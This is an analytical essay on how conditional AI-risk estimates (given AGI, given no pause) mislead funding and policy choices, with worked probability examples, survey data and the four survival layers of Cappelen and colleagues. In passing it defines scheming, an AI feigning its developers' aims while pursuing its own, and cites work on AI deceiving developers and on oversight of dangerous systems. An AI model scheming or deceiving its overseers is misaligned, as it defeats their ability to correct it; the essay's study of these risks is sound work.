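# How the choice of conditioning event distorts strategic conclusions about AI risk

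## What a conditional risk estimate says

A conditional risk estimate is the probability of a disaster, assuming that something else happens first. An example is "If AGI is built, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20%." Here, AGI being built is the conditioning event and 20% is the conditional risk. The total risk is the probability of catastrophe whether or not the conditioning event happens. It can be much lower than the conditional risk or, for some conditions, higher.

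Some published estimates of the danger from advanced AI are conditional and others are unconditional, and it is often hard to tell which kind a given figure is. The difference matters to anyone who uses these figures to decide where money or political effort should go, because a conditional estimate covers only the futures in which its condition holds. An estimate that begins "if AGI is built" leaves out the futures in which nobody builds it, so it gives no information about the value of making those futures more likely.

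### Terms

Probability here means degree of belief. Nobody can count how many civilisations have survived the invention of AGI, so a figure of 10% expresses how strongly a person expects the outcome, given what they know. In April 2020, Michael Aird of the research group Convergence Analysis announced a collection of such figures in the post *Database of existential risk estimates*. When a reader asked how to interpret the probabilities, Aird answered that many of the original sources were not explicit, but that he generally took their numbers as degrees of belief, even where past frequencies had informed them.

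A conditional probability is a degree of belief on the supposition that some event has occurred. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from March 2020, gives a simple example. A fair die shows a two with probability one in six, but someone who learns that the roll came up even should raise that to one in three. The three odd outcomes are ruled out, so the three even ones now share all the probability. In symbols, P(D|B), read "the probability of D given B", equals P(D and B) divided by P(B).

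AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but authors define the threshold differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, described below, instead asked about AI that would make it economically feasible to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those roles include physical jobs such as barber and builder, and some respondents said that including physical work made their predicted dates later. Two people who both write "given AGI" may therefore be conditioning on quite different events.

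An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition similar to the philosopher Toby Ord's. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In the podcast interview, Ord doubted that an AI that went badly wrong would want to kill everyone, but he still counted the result as an existential catastrophe because humans would no longer direct their own future.

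A policy lever is anything an actor can do that changes the probability of an event in the model. Safety research mostly changes the risk given AGI, while a treaty against building AGI changes the probability that AGI arrives at all. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowing of frontier AI development by a company or a state, or under an agreement. It may well change both probabilities, since it can delay AGI and leave more time for safety research.

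### From conditional risk to total risk

The law of total probability connects the two kinds of estimate. Let D be catastrophe and B the event that AGI is built. Every future either contains B or does not, so

P(D) = P(B) P(D|B) + P(not B) P(D|not B).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a probability of 60% and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is built and zero otherwise. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, AGI appears in sixty, and twelve of those end in catastrophe. The same twelve catastrophes are 20% of the futures with AGI and 12% of all futures.

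One journalist could therefore quote the forecaster as putting the risk from AI at 20%, another could quote 12%, and both quotes would be accurate. Readers who saw both might think that the forecaster had changed their mind or that two forecasters disagreed.

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at 10%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he broke this into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition in charge of the future. The conditional risk is therefore 20%, and multiplying it by the 50% chance gives 10%. (Joe Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI multiplies probabilities in the same way across six steps.) Ord treated the figures as rough, saying that 10% was not all that different from 2% in a field with so little evidence,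 and that both would justify similar actions.

Ord's sum omits the formula's second term, P(not B) P(D|not B). He can leave it out only because his D is catastrophe caused by AI that has outgrown human control. If D means existential catastrophe from any cause, futures without AGI also carry risk. Ord put engineered pandemics at about one in thirty over the same century, and all risks together at about one in six. The zero in the worked example is a similar simplification.

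A reader also cannot work back from a total to its parts. A total risk of 12% could come from a 60% chance of AGI and a 20% risk given AGI, from certainty of AGI and a 12% risk, or from a 20% chance of AGI and a 60% risk. People with these three views agree on the total but would have quite different reasons to support safety research or to oppose building AGI. An estimate can safely leave out P(B) if it is used to choose between actions that change neither P(B) nor the risk in futures without B, but some actions now under debate are meant specifically to change P(B).

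### Aird's two sheets

A spreadsheet that Aird announced in 2020 is an early example of keeping the two kinds of estimate separate. He last updated it in May 2023, so its figures are out of date, but its layout is still instructive. Aird (2020) tried to put unconditional estimates on one sheet, conditional estimates on the next, and estimates of less extreme events on another. Ord's 10% went on the first sheet, his 20% on the second, and his 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity on the third. Ord's view of nuclear war was split in the same way, into a 5% chance of full-scale war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which together give a total of one in a thousand.

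The entries for the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah show how widely one person's estimates can vary with the condition. Aird recorded Shah's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans as about 5%. The estimate was about 10% if longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, made no additional effort to prevent it, and about 70% if there were a "discontinuous takeoff", a sudden jump in what AI can do. Shah held the 70% figure with much less confidence, and Aird cautioned that he was interpreting remarks that Shah may not have meant very literally. Even so, a writer who left out the conditions could attribute 5%, 10% or 70% to Shah and cite a source for each.

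In a comment on the announcement, a reader argued that unconditional estimates do not bear directly on decisions. People who hear that there is a 5% chance of everyone dying may dismiss the speaker as a crank, or accept the 5% as a fate that already accounts for anything anyone will do. The reader thought they would see that something could be done if they heard instead that the chance is 10% if humanity fails to take the problem seriously. Aird replied that a speaker can explain this, and that unconditional estimates still help with setting priorities, since he would act differently if he believed AI was a hundred times as dangerous as engineered pandemics than if he believed the reverse. But he granted that the most useful estimates would come in pairs, one assuming that a group of people does nothing about the risk and one assuming that many of them work on it. Such pairs were scarce.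 In the May 2020 version, the conditional sheet had four entries on AI, and only Shah's 10% was conditional on what people choose to do, while the other three were conditional on something about the technology.

An unconditional risk estimate includes a forecast of human behaviour. Ord is unusually open about this in *The Precipice* (2020). He says his figures allow for a substantial response to the growing danger, and that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. By his own account, then, his 10% estimate understates the risk of carrying on as at present.

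### An estimate with no stated condition

Most people who give a figure explain less than Ord did. The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean answer was 34.1% and the median was 25%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

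The organisers attached no condition to the question. They also named no cause, so the answers cover nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and one respondent was thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. A literal answer would be a total risk, averaged over futures with and without a pause, and with strong regulation or none, each weighted by how likely the respondent thinks it is.

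Whether respondents did this is unknown. Imagining that AI development continues roughly as it does today, and reporting the risk in that case, is at least as natural. That risk is conditional on no pause. The gap between the two readings could be large. For example, a respondent might give a lasting international pause a 30% chance and put the risk at 5% with the pause and 35% without it (the numbers are invented). The total risk is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.26. This respondent might report 26% or 35%, depending on which reading they used, and nobody asked respondents which one that was.

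Respondents' comments suggest different views on the chance of a pause. One reasoned that competition between companies and countries means superintelligence will get built, and could not see how humans would keep control of it. That view leaves little chance of a pause. Another wanted a slowdown or moratorium to have its own funding category while admitting that it would be difficult to achieve, and so presumably gave it some chance of happening. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive at all probably affected the answers less. Nearly three quarters of the respondents gave at least even odds of AGI by 2035, so most of them must have thought it very likely by 2100. For someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2100 at 95%, a total AI risk of 25% corresponds to a conditional risk of about 26%.

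The median of 25% describes only the views of the respondents, whom the organisers had invited to a meeting about existential risk. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. For an earlier summit, a committee of eight advisers had picked some of the guests, partly by how helpful they would be to other attendees. One critic objected that the organisers had selected heavily for agreement with a particular cluster of views, and an organiser accepted that as fair for an event on this subject. People who think AGI is remote, or the danger slight, also seldom become leaders in AI safety.

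AI researchers at large gave lower estimates in 2023 when asked a similar question, also without a condition. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%. That question concerned AI alone and set no date, so these figures may differ from the summit's for several reasons, including differences in respondents' unstated assumptions.

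One group of respondents did receive the missing condition in writing. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard the researchers' question, with an added instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. Kestin and Soares think the added sentence may have raised the estimates. It is unlikely to explain most of the difference from 16.2%, because these people had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years later by ticking ranges. No second audience was asked the same question without the added sentence, so its effect can't be isolated. Still, *Artificial General Intelligence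 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that changes in framing produce substantially different answers in expert surveys.

### Five common conditions

Five conditioning events matter most for strategy, and each removes a different set of futures.

- "AGI is built" removes every future in which nobody builds it, whether because the attempt fails or because people decide against it.
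- "AGI arrives by a certain date" also removes the futures in which AGI comes later, including those in which somebody delayed it on purpose.
- "There is no pause" keeps only the futures in which frontier development goes on without a deliberate halt or slowing, much as in the sentence that Kestin and Soares added.
- "A catastrophe has happened" starts from the bad outcome and works back to its likely cause, as when Kauk had language models name the main cause of a supposed AI catastrophe and 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI.
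- "Takeover has been avoided" keeps only the futures in which AI systems have not seized control, and leaves open what else may go wrong in them.

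## When conditioning changes which action looks best

Conditioning on an event leaves some futures out, but it does not always lead to a worse decision. A funder who assumes that AGI is built and a funder who does not assume this might rank two safety research projects the same way. If one of the projects were instead a campaign for a treaty against building AGI, the funders could rank the two in opposite orders.

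### What an effort does to total risk

Let x be the amount of some effort, such as dollars spent on research or on lobbying. Every probability in the law of total probability may depend on x. Since P(not B) = 1 − P(B), the law reads

P(D) = P(B) P(D|B) + [1 − P(B)] P(D|not B).

Differentiating with the product rule gives four terms, two of which contain dP(B)/dx. Collecting those two gives

dP(D)/dx = (dP(B)/dx) [P(D|B) − P(D|not B)] + P(B) dP(D|B)/dx + P(not B) dP(D|not B)/dx.

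The left side is the change in total risk from a little more effort, so a negative number is good news. The right side has one term for each way an effort can change total risk:

- (dP(B)/dx) [P(D|B) − P(D|not B)] is the effect of making AGI more or less likely. It equals the change in AGI's probability times the extra danger of futures with AGI. A treaty campaign works mainly through this term.
- P(B) dP(D|B)/dx is the effect of making futures with AGI safer, which is what most safety research is for. The weight P(B) is there because the research does nothing in futures where nobody builds AGI.
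- P(not B) dP(D|not B)/dx is the effect on futures without AGI. It is zero if D means catastrophe caused by AGI. If D means catastrophe from any cause, work against engineered pandemics belongs partly here.

An analyst who reports only P(D|B) sees only dP(D|B)/dx, which measures the benefit to futures with AGI without weighting it by how likely those futures are.

The forecaster who gave AGI a 60% chance put the risk at 20% if it is built and zero otherwise, for a total of 12%. Suppose a grant could pay for either research that lowers the risk given AGI from 20% to 19% or a treaty campaign that lowers the chance of AGI from 60% to 56%. The research would cut total risk to 0.6 × 0.19 = 11.4%, and the campaign would cut it to 0.56 × 0.2 = 11.2%, so the campaign would reduce it more. An analyst looking only at the risk given AGI would credit the research with a one-percentage-point reduction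 and the campaign with none.

These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones reverse the result. If the campaign could lower the chance of AGI only to 58%, total risk would be 11.6% and the research would be the better use of the money. When futures without AGI carry no risk, total risk is P(B) times P(D|B), so cutting either factor by the same proportion reduces total risk equally. Analysts need evidence to judge which factor a given grant can cut by a larger proportion, and they cannot make that comparison if they have already assumed B.

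Leaving out the probability of AGI doesn't affect a choice between two research projects that both work only by making AGI safer, because that probability scales both benefits by the same factor. It matters when the alternative lies outside AI. With a 60% chance of AGI, cutting the risk given AGI by one percentage point cuts total risk by 0.6 points. A pandemic programme that cuts total risk by 0.8 points reduces it more, even though one point looks larger than 0.8.

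The difference P(D|B) − P(D|not B) can also be negative. If AGI would protect people from pandemics or war and were not very dangerous itself, preventing it would raise total risk. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* concluded that for people who think the risk from AGI is low and worry more about other existential risks, the best AI policy may be to do nothing or even to speed AI up. Even an accurate estimate of P(D|B) isn't enough to determine whether they are right, because the answer also depends on P(D|not B).

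The same reasoning applies when some catastrophes are worse than others. If a loss can occur only when some event happens, the expected loss is the event's probability times the average loss given the event (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Someone who studies only that average will again miss whatever changes the event's probability.

### A test for harmless conditioning

Conditioning on B is sure to leave the ranking of actions unchanged if two things are true:

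1. No available action changes the probability of B.
2. All available actions do equally well if B fails.

The proof is short. Write R(a) for the total risk if the actor takes action a, and R(a|B) for the risk given B if the actor takes it. By condition 1, B has the same probability p whatever the actor does, and p must be above zero for conditioning on B to make sense. By condition 2, the risk without B is the same number c for every action. Therefore

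R(a) = p R(a|B) + (1 − p) c.

For any two actions a and a′, the terms containing c cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

R(a) − R(a′) = p [R(a|B) − R(a′|B)].

Since p is positive, both differences have the same sign. Whichever action has the lower risk given B also has the lower total risk.

Two research projects pass the test if both aim to make AGI safer and neither affects whether anyone builds it. A treaty campaign fails condition 1. Pandemic preparedness fails condition 2 if D covers all causes, because it would do good in futures without AGI, where the research would not. A ranking can still happen to stay the same when the conditions fail, for instance if one action is better in every respect.

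Passing the test means only that conditioning keeps the actions in the same order. It still inflates every difference between them by a factor of 1/p, or about 1.7 when p is 60%, so a funder could choose the right project and still pay too much for it. If the funder considers the cost of each project as well as its effect on risk, condition 2 becomes harder to meet, because an expensive project wastes more money than a cheap one when AGI never arrives.

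The test is closely related to the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, a statistician who published a set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty in 1954. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells Savage's story illustrating the principle, in which a businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and would also buy if he knew the Republican would, so he concludes that he should buy without waiting to find out.

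Because the principle relied on an undefined notion of knowing, Savage used it to motivate more formal postulates rather than as an axiom. One of these postulates corresponds to condition 2. Under this postulate, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event does not occur, replacing those consequences with other shared ones cannot change which act a person prefers (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*). *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains this with bets on a horse race. If two bets pay the same amount when horse C wins, a gambler choosing between them can ignore the possibility that C wins.

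The businessman's reasoning also depends on condition 1, which the story assumes. Pearl credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a counterexample in which the election is for mayor and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Suppose owning the property is worth 1 to him whoever wins, a Democratic victory makes him worse off by 20, and buying makes that victory ten percentage points more likely. He is better off by 1 as an owner under either mayor, but buying leaves him worse off by 1 on average, since 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.

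A student could use the same bad argument to avoid studying for an exam. Either the student will pass or they won't, and in both cases they will have more fun if they don't study. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* rejects this way of dividing up the possibilities unless the student is sure that studying has no effect on the chance of passing. Someone makes the same mistake if they assume that AGI will be built and then find no benefit in trying to prevent it.

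Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases where the event is independent of the act. Pearl considers that too strict and excludes only causal dependence. In Pearl's notation, the requirement is P(B|do(f)) = P(B|do(g)), where "do" means that someone carries out the act, as opposed to an observer learning that it happened. A mere correlation between the act and B is allowed. (This distinction returns with pauses, which governments may be more likely to adopt when AI already looks dangerous.)

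Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* combines both conditions in one principle and illustrates it with a bet that the world ends tonight. Taking the bet has no effect on whether the world ends, and if it does end, nobody can collect. A person offered the bet can therefore decide by supposing that the world survives. Orthodox causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about, satisfies the principle. Gallow proves that, given minimal assumptions, the principle is incompatible with any theory whose advice stays the same as people change their minds about what they are likely to do.

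The rival theories matter here only when an actor's choice is evidence about something the choice does not cause. For example, a government might take its own decision to pause as a sign that rival governments, reasoning in the same way, will pause too. If it counts that evidence when choosing, it should apply condition 1 to the probability of B given each action, whether or not the action causes the change in probability. The proof then holds as before.

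### The composition effect

A policy that changes P(B) can also change P(D|B) without making any future more or less dangerous. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and somebody builds AGI in all of them. In 50 the developers are careful and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and in the other 50 they are reckless and the risk is 50%. On average, 5 of the careful futures and 25 of the reckless ones end in catastrophe, so the overall risk is 30%.

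Now a government adopts a rule that stops AGI in half of the careful futures and none of the reckless ones, perhaps because only careful developers obey it. Assume that futures without AGI carry no AI risk. The 25 careful futures that still have AGI contribute 2.5 catastrophes, and the reckless ones contribute 25 as before. Total risk falls to 27.5%. But only 75 futures now have AGI, so the risk given AGI rises to 27.5 out of 75, or 36.7%.

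The conditional risk rose only because different futures now meet the condition, which is a composition effect. The rule removed futures that were safer than average, so the average danger of the rest went up. A rule that stopped half of the reckless futures would lower both figures.

| Policy | Futures with AGI | Catastrophes | Total risk | Risk given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
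| Rule stops AGI in 25 careful futures | 75 | 27.5 | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Rule stops AGI in 25 reckless futures | 75 | 17.5 | 17.5% | 23.3% |
| Rule replaces careful developers with reckless ones in 25 futures | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

The rule that stops only careful developers can backfire. If reckless developers build AGI in the futures where careful ones have to stop, reckless developers build it in 75 futures and total risk rises to 40%, as the table's last row shows. An opponent of the rule could also cite the rise in risk given AGI from 30% to 36.7%, but risk given AGI rises whether the careful developers' projects end or others take them over. Only total risk shows whether the rule does harm.

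The derivative formula gives the right answer, but its terms are easy to misread. For a change this large, the effect through AGI's probability is the drop of 25 percentage points times the original risk of 30%, a gain of 7.5 points. The effect through P(D|B) is the rise of 6.7 points times the new probability of 75%, a loss of 5 points. The true gain is therefore 2.5 points. The loss is a correction to the first term and does not mean that anyone became more careless. The first term assigns the 25 removed futures the average risk of 30%, but each carried a risk of only 10%.

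For the same reason, if D covers catastrophes from every cause, the rule helps only if the futures it stops would face a risk below 10% without AGI. The assumption about futures without AGI should not be checked against the 30% average, because the rule does not stop the reckless futures.

Pearl describes a medical version called stage migration. When doctors get better at detecting a disease, they reclassify some people from healthy to ill. These people are sicker than those still classed as healthy but less sick than the patients already diagnosed, so average survival rises in both groups even if treatment has not improved.

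### Post-treatment bias

In statistics, post-treatment bias is the distortion that comes from controlling for something the treatment affects, or from selecting cases by it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a treatment that keeps alive weak patients who would otherwise have died. The treated survivors may then be frailer on average than the untreated survivors, so comparing the two groups can make a good treatment look harmful. In an example from *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects*, an aggressive treatment has no effect on any patient's chance of a heart attack, but it appears to have one among patients who develop kidney failure because it changes which patients develop it.

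*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes two ways this kind of conditioning can go wrong. If the treatment works partly by changing the variable, controlling for the variable removes that part of the effect. An estimate that assumes AGI, for example, leaves out a treaty's effect on the chance of AGI. Selecting on the variable can also create a false correlation between the treatment and other causes of the outcome, as in the composition effect. The textbook's example is a study of how education affects wages that includes only people with jobs, even though education affects who has a job.

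In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) deliberately conditioned on such a variable to show how large the resulting error can be. They showed 1,234 people recruited online a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid in office. The endorsement lowered the average rating by 0.214 points (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.301). Most participants leaned Democratic, so this drop is unsurprising.

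After reading the biography, participants also placed Eid on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The researchers used these answers to split the sample into people who placed Eid within one point of their own position and people who placed Eid further away. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257 points in the close group and lower it by 0.460 in the distant group, and both results were statistically significant. When the researchers kept the sample whole and controlled for ideological distance, the apparent effect was 0.057 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

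The endorsement changed who counted as close. It raised Eid's average placement from 3.8 to 4.8, towards the conservative end. As a result, people in the close group who read about the endorsement averaged 4.6 on the scale themselves, while those who did not averaged 3.7. The comparison was therefore partly between conservatives and moderates, and conservatives are more likely to favour a judge whom Trump likes. The two subgroup results also cannot be combined to recover the true effect. Weighted by group size, they average a fall of about 0.15 points, smaller than the true fall of 0.214, because the endorsement also moved people from one group to the other.

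Montgomery and colleagues also looked for the same practice in 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014, and found it in 35. Those experiments were randomised, so the researchers who ran them could have compared the full groups. Forecasters of AI risk have no such comparison to check their answers against.

Medical researchers often deal with the survivor problem by estimating the effect only among patients who would survive under either treatment, as *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) explains. In the example of the rule that stops careful developers, the equivalent group is the 75 futures in which somebody builds AGI with or without the rule. The risk in those futures is 36.7% either way, so the rule has no effect on them. In the other 25 futures, the rule cuts the risk from 10% to zero, which accounts for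 the whole 2.5-point fall in total risk. Nobody can see which futures belong to which group, just as nobody can see how the same patient would fare under both treatments, so this approach depends on further assumptions.

As a simpler precaution, Montgomery and colleagues recommend using only variables that the treatment cannot affect, preferably measured beforehand. In surveys, however, asking the questions first may change how people respond to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For AI risk, the equivalent precaution is to condition on facts that no available action can change. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* made a similar recommendation, saying that the most useful figures give the probability of a bad outcome under particular facts about misalignment and a particular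 strategy for reducing the risk.

How hard it is to control advanced AI with a given method is a fact of this kind. Research may reveal the difficulty but cannot change it, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 may not hold, because some strategies could do better than others whether the method turns out to be easy or hard to use. An analyst would then need to know the risk under each strategy in both cases and the probability of each case.

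Other conditions can be influenced, though they look like fixed facts. A third commenter described using one risk estimate if "scheming" arises and another if it doesn't. Scheming means that an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own, and whether it happens depends partly on how developers train their systems. Research that made scheming less likely might leave both estimates unchanged, and its benefit would appear only in the probability of scheming.

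## Conditioning on AGI being built

Whether AGI is built is more clearly a human choice than whether AI systems scheme. Companies decide whether to train the systems, investors whether to fund them, and governments whether to allow them. An estimate of risk "given AGI" assumes that all of these decisions favored building it. In 2022 and 2023, two large funders of AI safety work included this condition in essay contests meant to test their own views.

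### Two essay contests

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold et al., 2022) listed three probabilities that entrants could try to change. The starting figures were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, a member of the team.

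| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

AGI here meant AI that could do any human job at a cost of $25 an hour or less, or AI with comparably profound effects. AI that caused human extinction automatically counted as AGI.

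None of the three propositions covered the total risk, but Beckstead described the rough shape of his forecast, which gave a year at the start of the period about twice the probability of a year at the end of the century. That implies about a 41% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2070, and so a total risk of about 6% from AGI built by then.

The large prizes rewarded changes in forecasts, but a forecast can stay the same while the case for an action changes completely. Suppose an entrant had shown that a well-funded treaty campaign would lower the chance of AGI this century from 60% to 50%. If the 15% risk applied to AGI whenever it came, the campaign would cut total risk by 1.5 percentage points. A fund with hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate would surely want to know that. But the essay would not have changed any of the three probabilities unless the judges also thought somebody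 would run the campaign.

One commenter on the announcement made a related complaint that entrants would presumably treat some important arguments as out of scope, such as that the risk is real but hard to affect, or that some other risk is easier to reduce. The fund left some room for such work by promising at least $50,000 each to the three analyses that most informed its overall perspective, and by admitting that it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem.

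FTX collapsed before the contest closed, and Beckstead warned entrants that nobody was likely to receive the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023), another large grantmaker, then ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes and no thresholds. It asked entrants for the probability of AGI by 2043 and for the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. Panellists' own answers to the second question ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two thirds of the marks were for changing judges' beliefs.

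The two questions use different dates, so readers cannot multiply the answers to get a total risk without first estimating the chance of AGI by 2070. Open Philanthropy also told entrants to address only one question, which was awkward for anyone writing about a policy that would make AGI both less likely and safer.

The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, including essays on what financial markets imply about AGI's arrival, on whether AI systems will deceive their developers by default, and on uncertainty in forecasts with many steps (by Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow). None of the six titles refers to a decision not to build AGI. This is weak evidence about the other 129 entries, and the judges said a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Still, neither contest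 question gave entrants much reason to write about that decision.

### Two figures from the same forecasters

Around the time of the first contest, the FTX Foundation put almost the same three questions to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. Eleven members answered. Their combined estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070, was 38%, and individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. They gave AGI a 73% chance of arriving by 2100.

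The same eleven had also estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and their combined answer was 25%. This question assumed only that no other catastrophe came first, not that AGI would be built.

The chance that nobody builds AGI explains most of the gap between the two answers. Multiplying the 38% risk if AGI is built by the 73% chance that it is built gives 28%, close to the 25% that the forecasters gave directly. The comparison is only rough, because the 38% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, with no deadline. Each combined figure also drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the odds of the rest, so the combined figures might not multiply exactly even if each forecaster's own answers did.

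Five of the eleven had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, before they joined the group. Their combined answers were 23% given AGI and 14% for takeover by 2100. Comparing the 38% with the 14% would greatly overstate how much the forecasters' backgrounds mattered, because the two figures also rest on different conditions.

A reader who has both kinds of figure can roughly estimate the value of prevention. If the average risk given AGI is 38%, lowering the chance of AGI by ten percentage points lowers total risk by about 3.8 points. Nobody asked the forecasters what that reduction would require.

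### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers have published a model that keeps the decision to build inside the estimate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to it.
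- Alignment: somebody builds it, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: it has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have them.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. The period is a few thousand years, so a ban has to last far longer than any pause now under discussion. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include AI systems holding political power while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom, although that would count as an AI takeover as the term is used here.

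Cappelen and colleagues compare the four layers to four weighted coins, tossed in turn until one lands heads. Humanity is doomed only if all four land tails. They therefore assign each layer a probability of success given that the earlier layers have failed, and multiply the four probabilities of failure to get the probability of doom. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand.

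One of the paper's invented examples is a "cultural plateau fan", who gives the technical plateau a 5% chance, the cultural plateau (a ban) 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%. For this person, the probability of doom is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 47.9%. If extremely powerful AI already exists, both plateaus have failed and only the last two factors remain, so the probability of doom is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

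Now suppose that this person can add ten percentage points to the chance that one layer works, leaving the other figures as they are.

| Change | Doom over all futures | Reduction (points) | Doom given powerful AI | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | – | 72% | – |
| Ban, from 30% to 40% | 41.0% | 6.8 | 72% | 0 |
| Alignment, from 20% to 30% | 41.9% | 6.0 | 63% | 9 |
| Oversight, from 10% to 20% | 42.6% | 5.3 | 64% | 8 |

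The ban is the best of the three options across all futures. If we consider only the futures in which powerful AI is built, the ban is worthless and alignment ranks first. The ranking changes only because the condition does, since the person's beliefs are the same in both comparisons.

Comparing equal ten-point steps assumes that the three steps would cost the same, and there is no evidence that they would. If the money that raises alignment's chance of success by ten points would raise the ban's by fewer than 8.75, alignment is the better purchase over all futures as well. Equal steps also favour whichever layer already looks most likely to work, because adding ten points to a layer with a chance s of success removes a fraction 0.1/(1 − s) of doom, which grows with s. Cutting a layer's chance of failure by a tenth would instead reduce doom by 4.8 points, whichever layer was chosen.

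The condition does not change the ranking for everyone. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the four layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success. Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points cuts this person's total risk by 4.3 points, while raising the chance of a ban by the same amount cuts it by 2.7. Alignment ranks first with or without the condition, and conditioning only leaves out the smaller benefit of the ban.

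The cultural plateau fan could safely have assumed only that powerful AI is technically possible. Under that assumption, the probability of doom is 50.4%. The ban step removes 7.2 points and the alignment step removes 6.3, so the ban step still ranks first, as it does over all futures. The assumption passes both parts of the test for harmless conditioning, because no funder can change whether the science is too hard, and if it is, no action affects the risk from powerful AI. In conversation, people can easily confuse this assumption with "AGI is built", which removes the option of a ban.

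The 6.8-point estimate for the ban is based on the assumption that the additional futures a stronger ban would stop are as dangerous as the average. Strengthening the ban by ten points stops powerful AI in another 9.5% of all futures, and at the average risk of 72%, that saves 6.8 points. If those futures mostly had careful governments and good safety research, and their risk were only 50%, the ban would save 4.75 points, less than alignment. The ban saves more than alignment only if the average risk in those additional futures is above 63%. This is the composition effect again, and it could instead increase the ban's benefit if governments tend to ban AI when it already looks dangerous.

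Two commentaries criticise the model's totals from opposite sides. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the method may overestimate doom because it overlooks some ways to survive, particularly futures with many rival superhuman AI systems. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper bound but doubt that the figures are much too high. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks the relations between the layers make doom more likely than a first estimate suggests.

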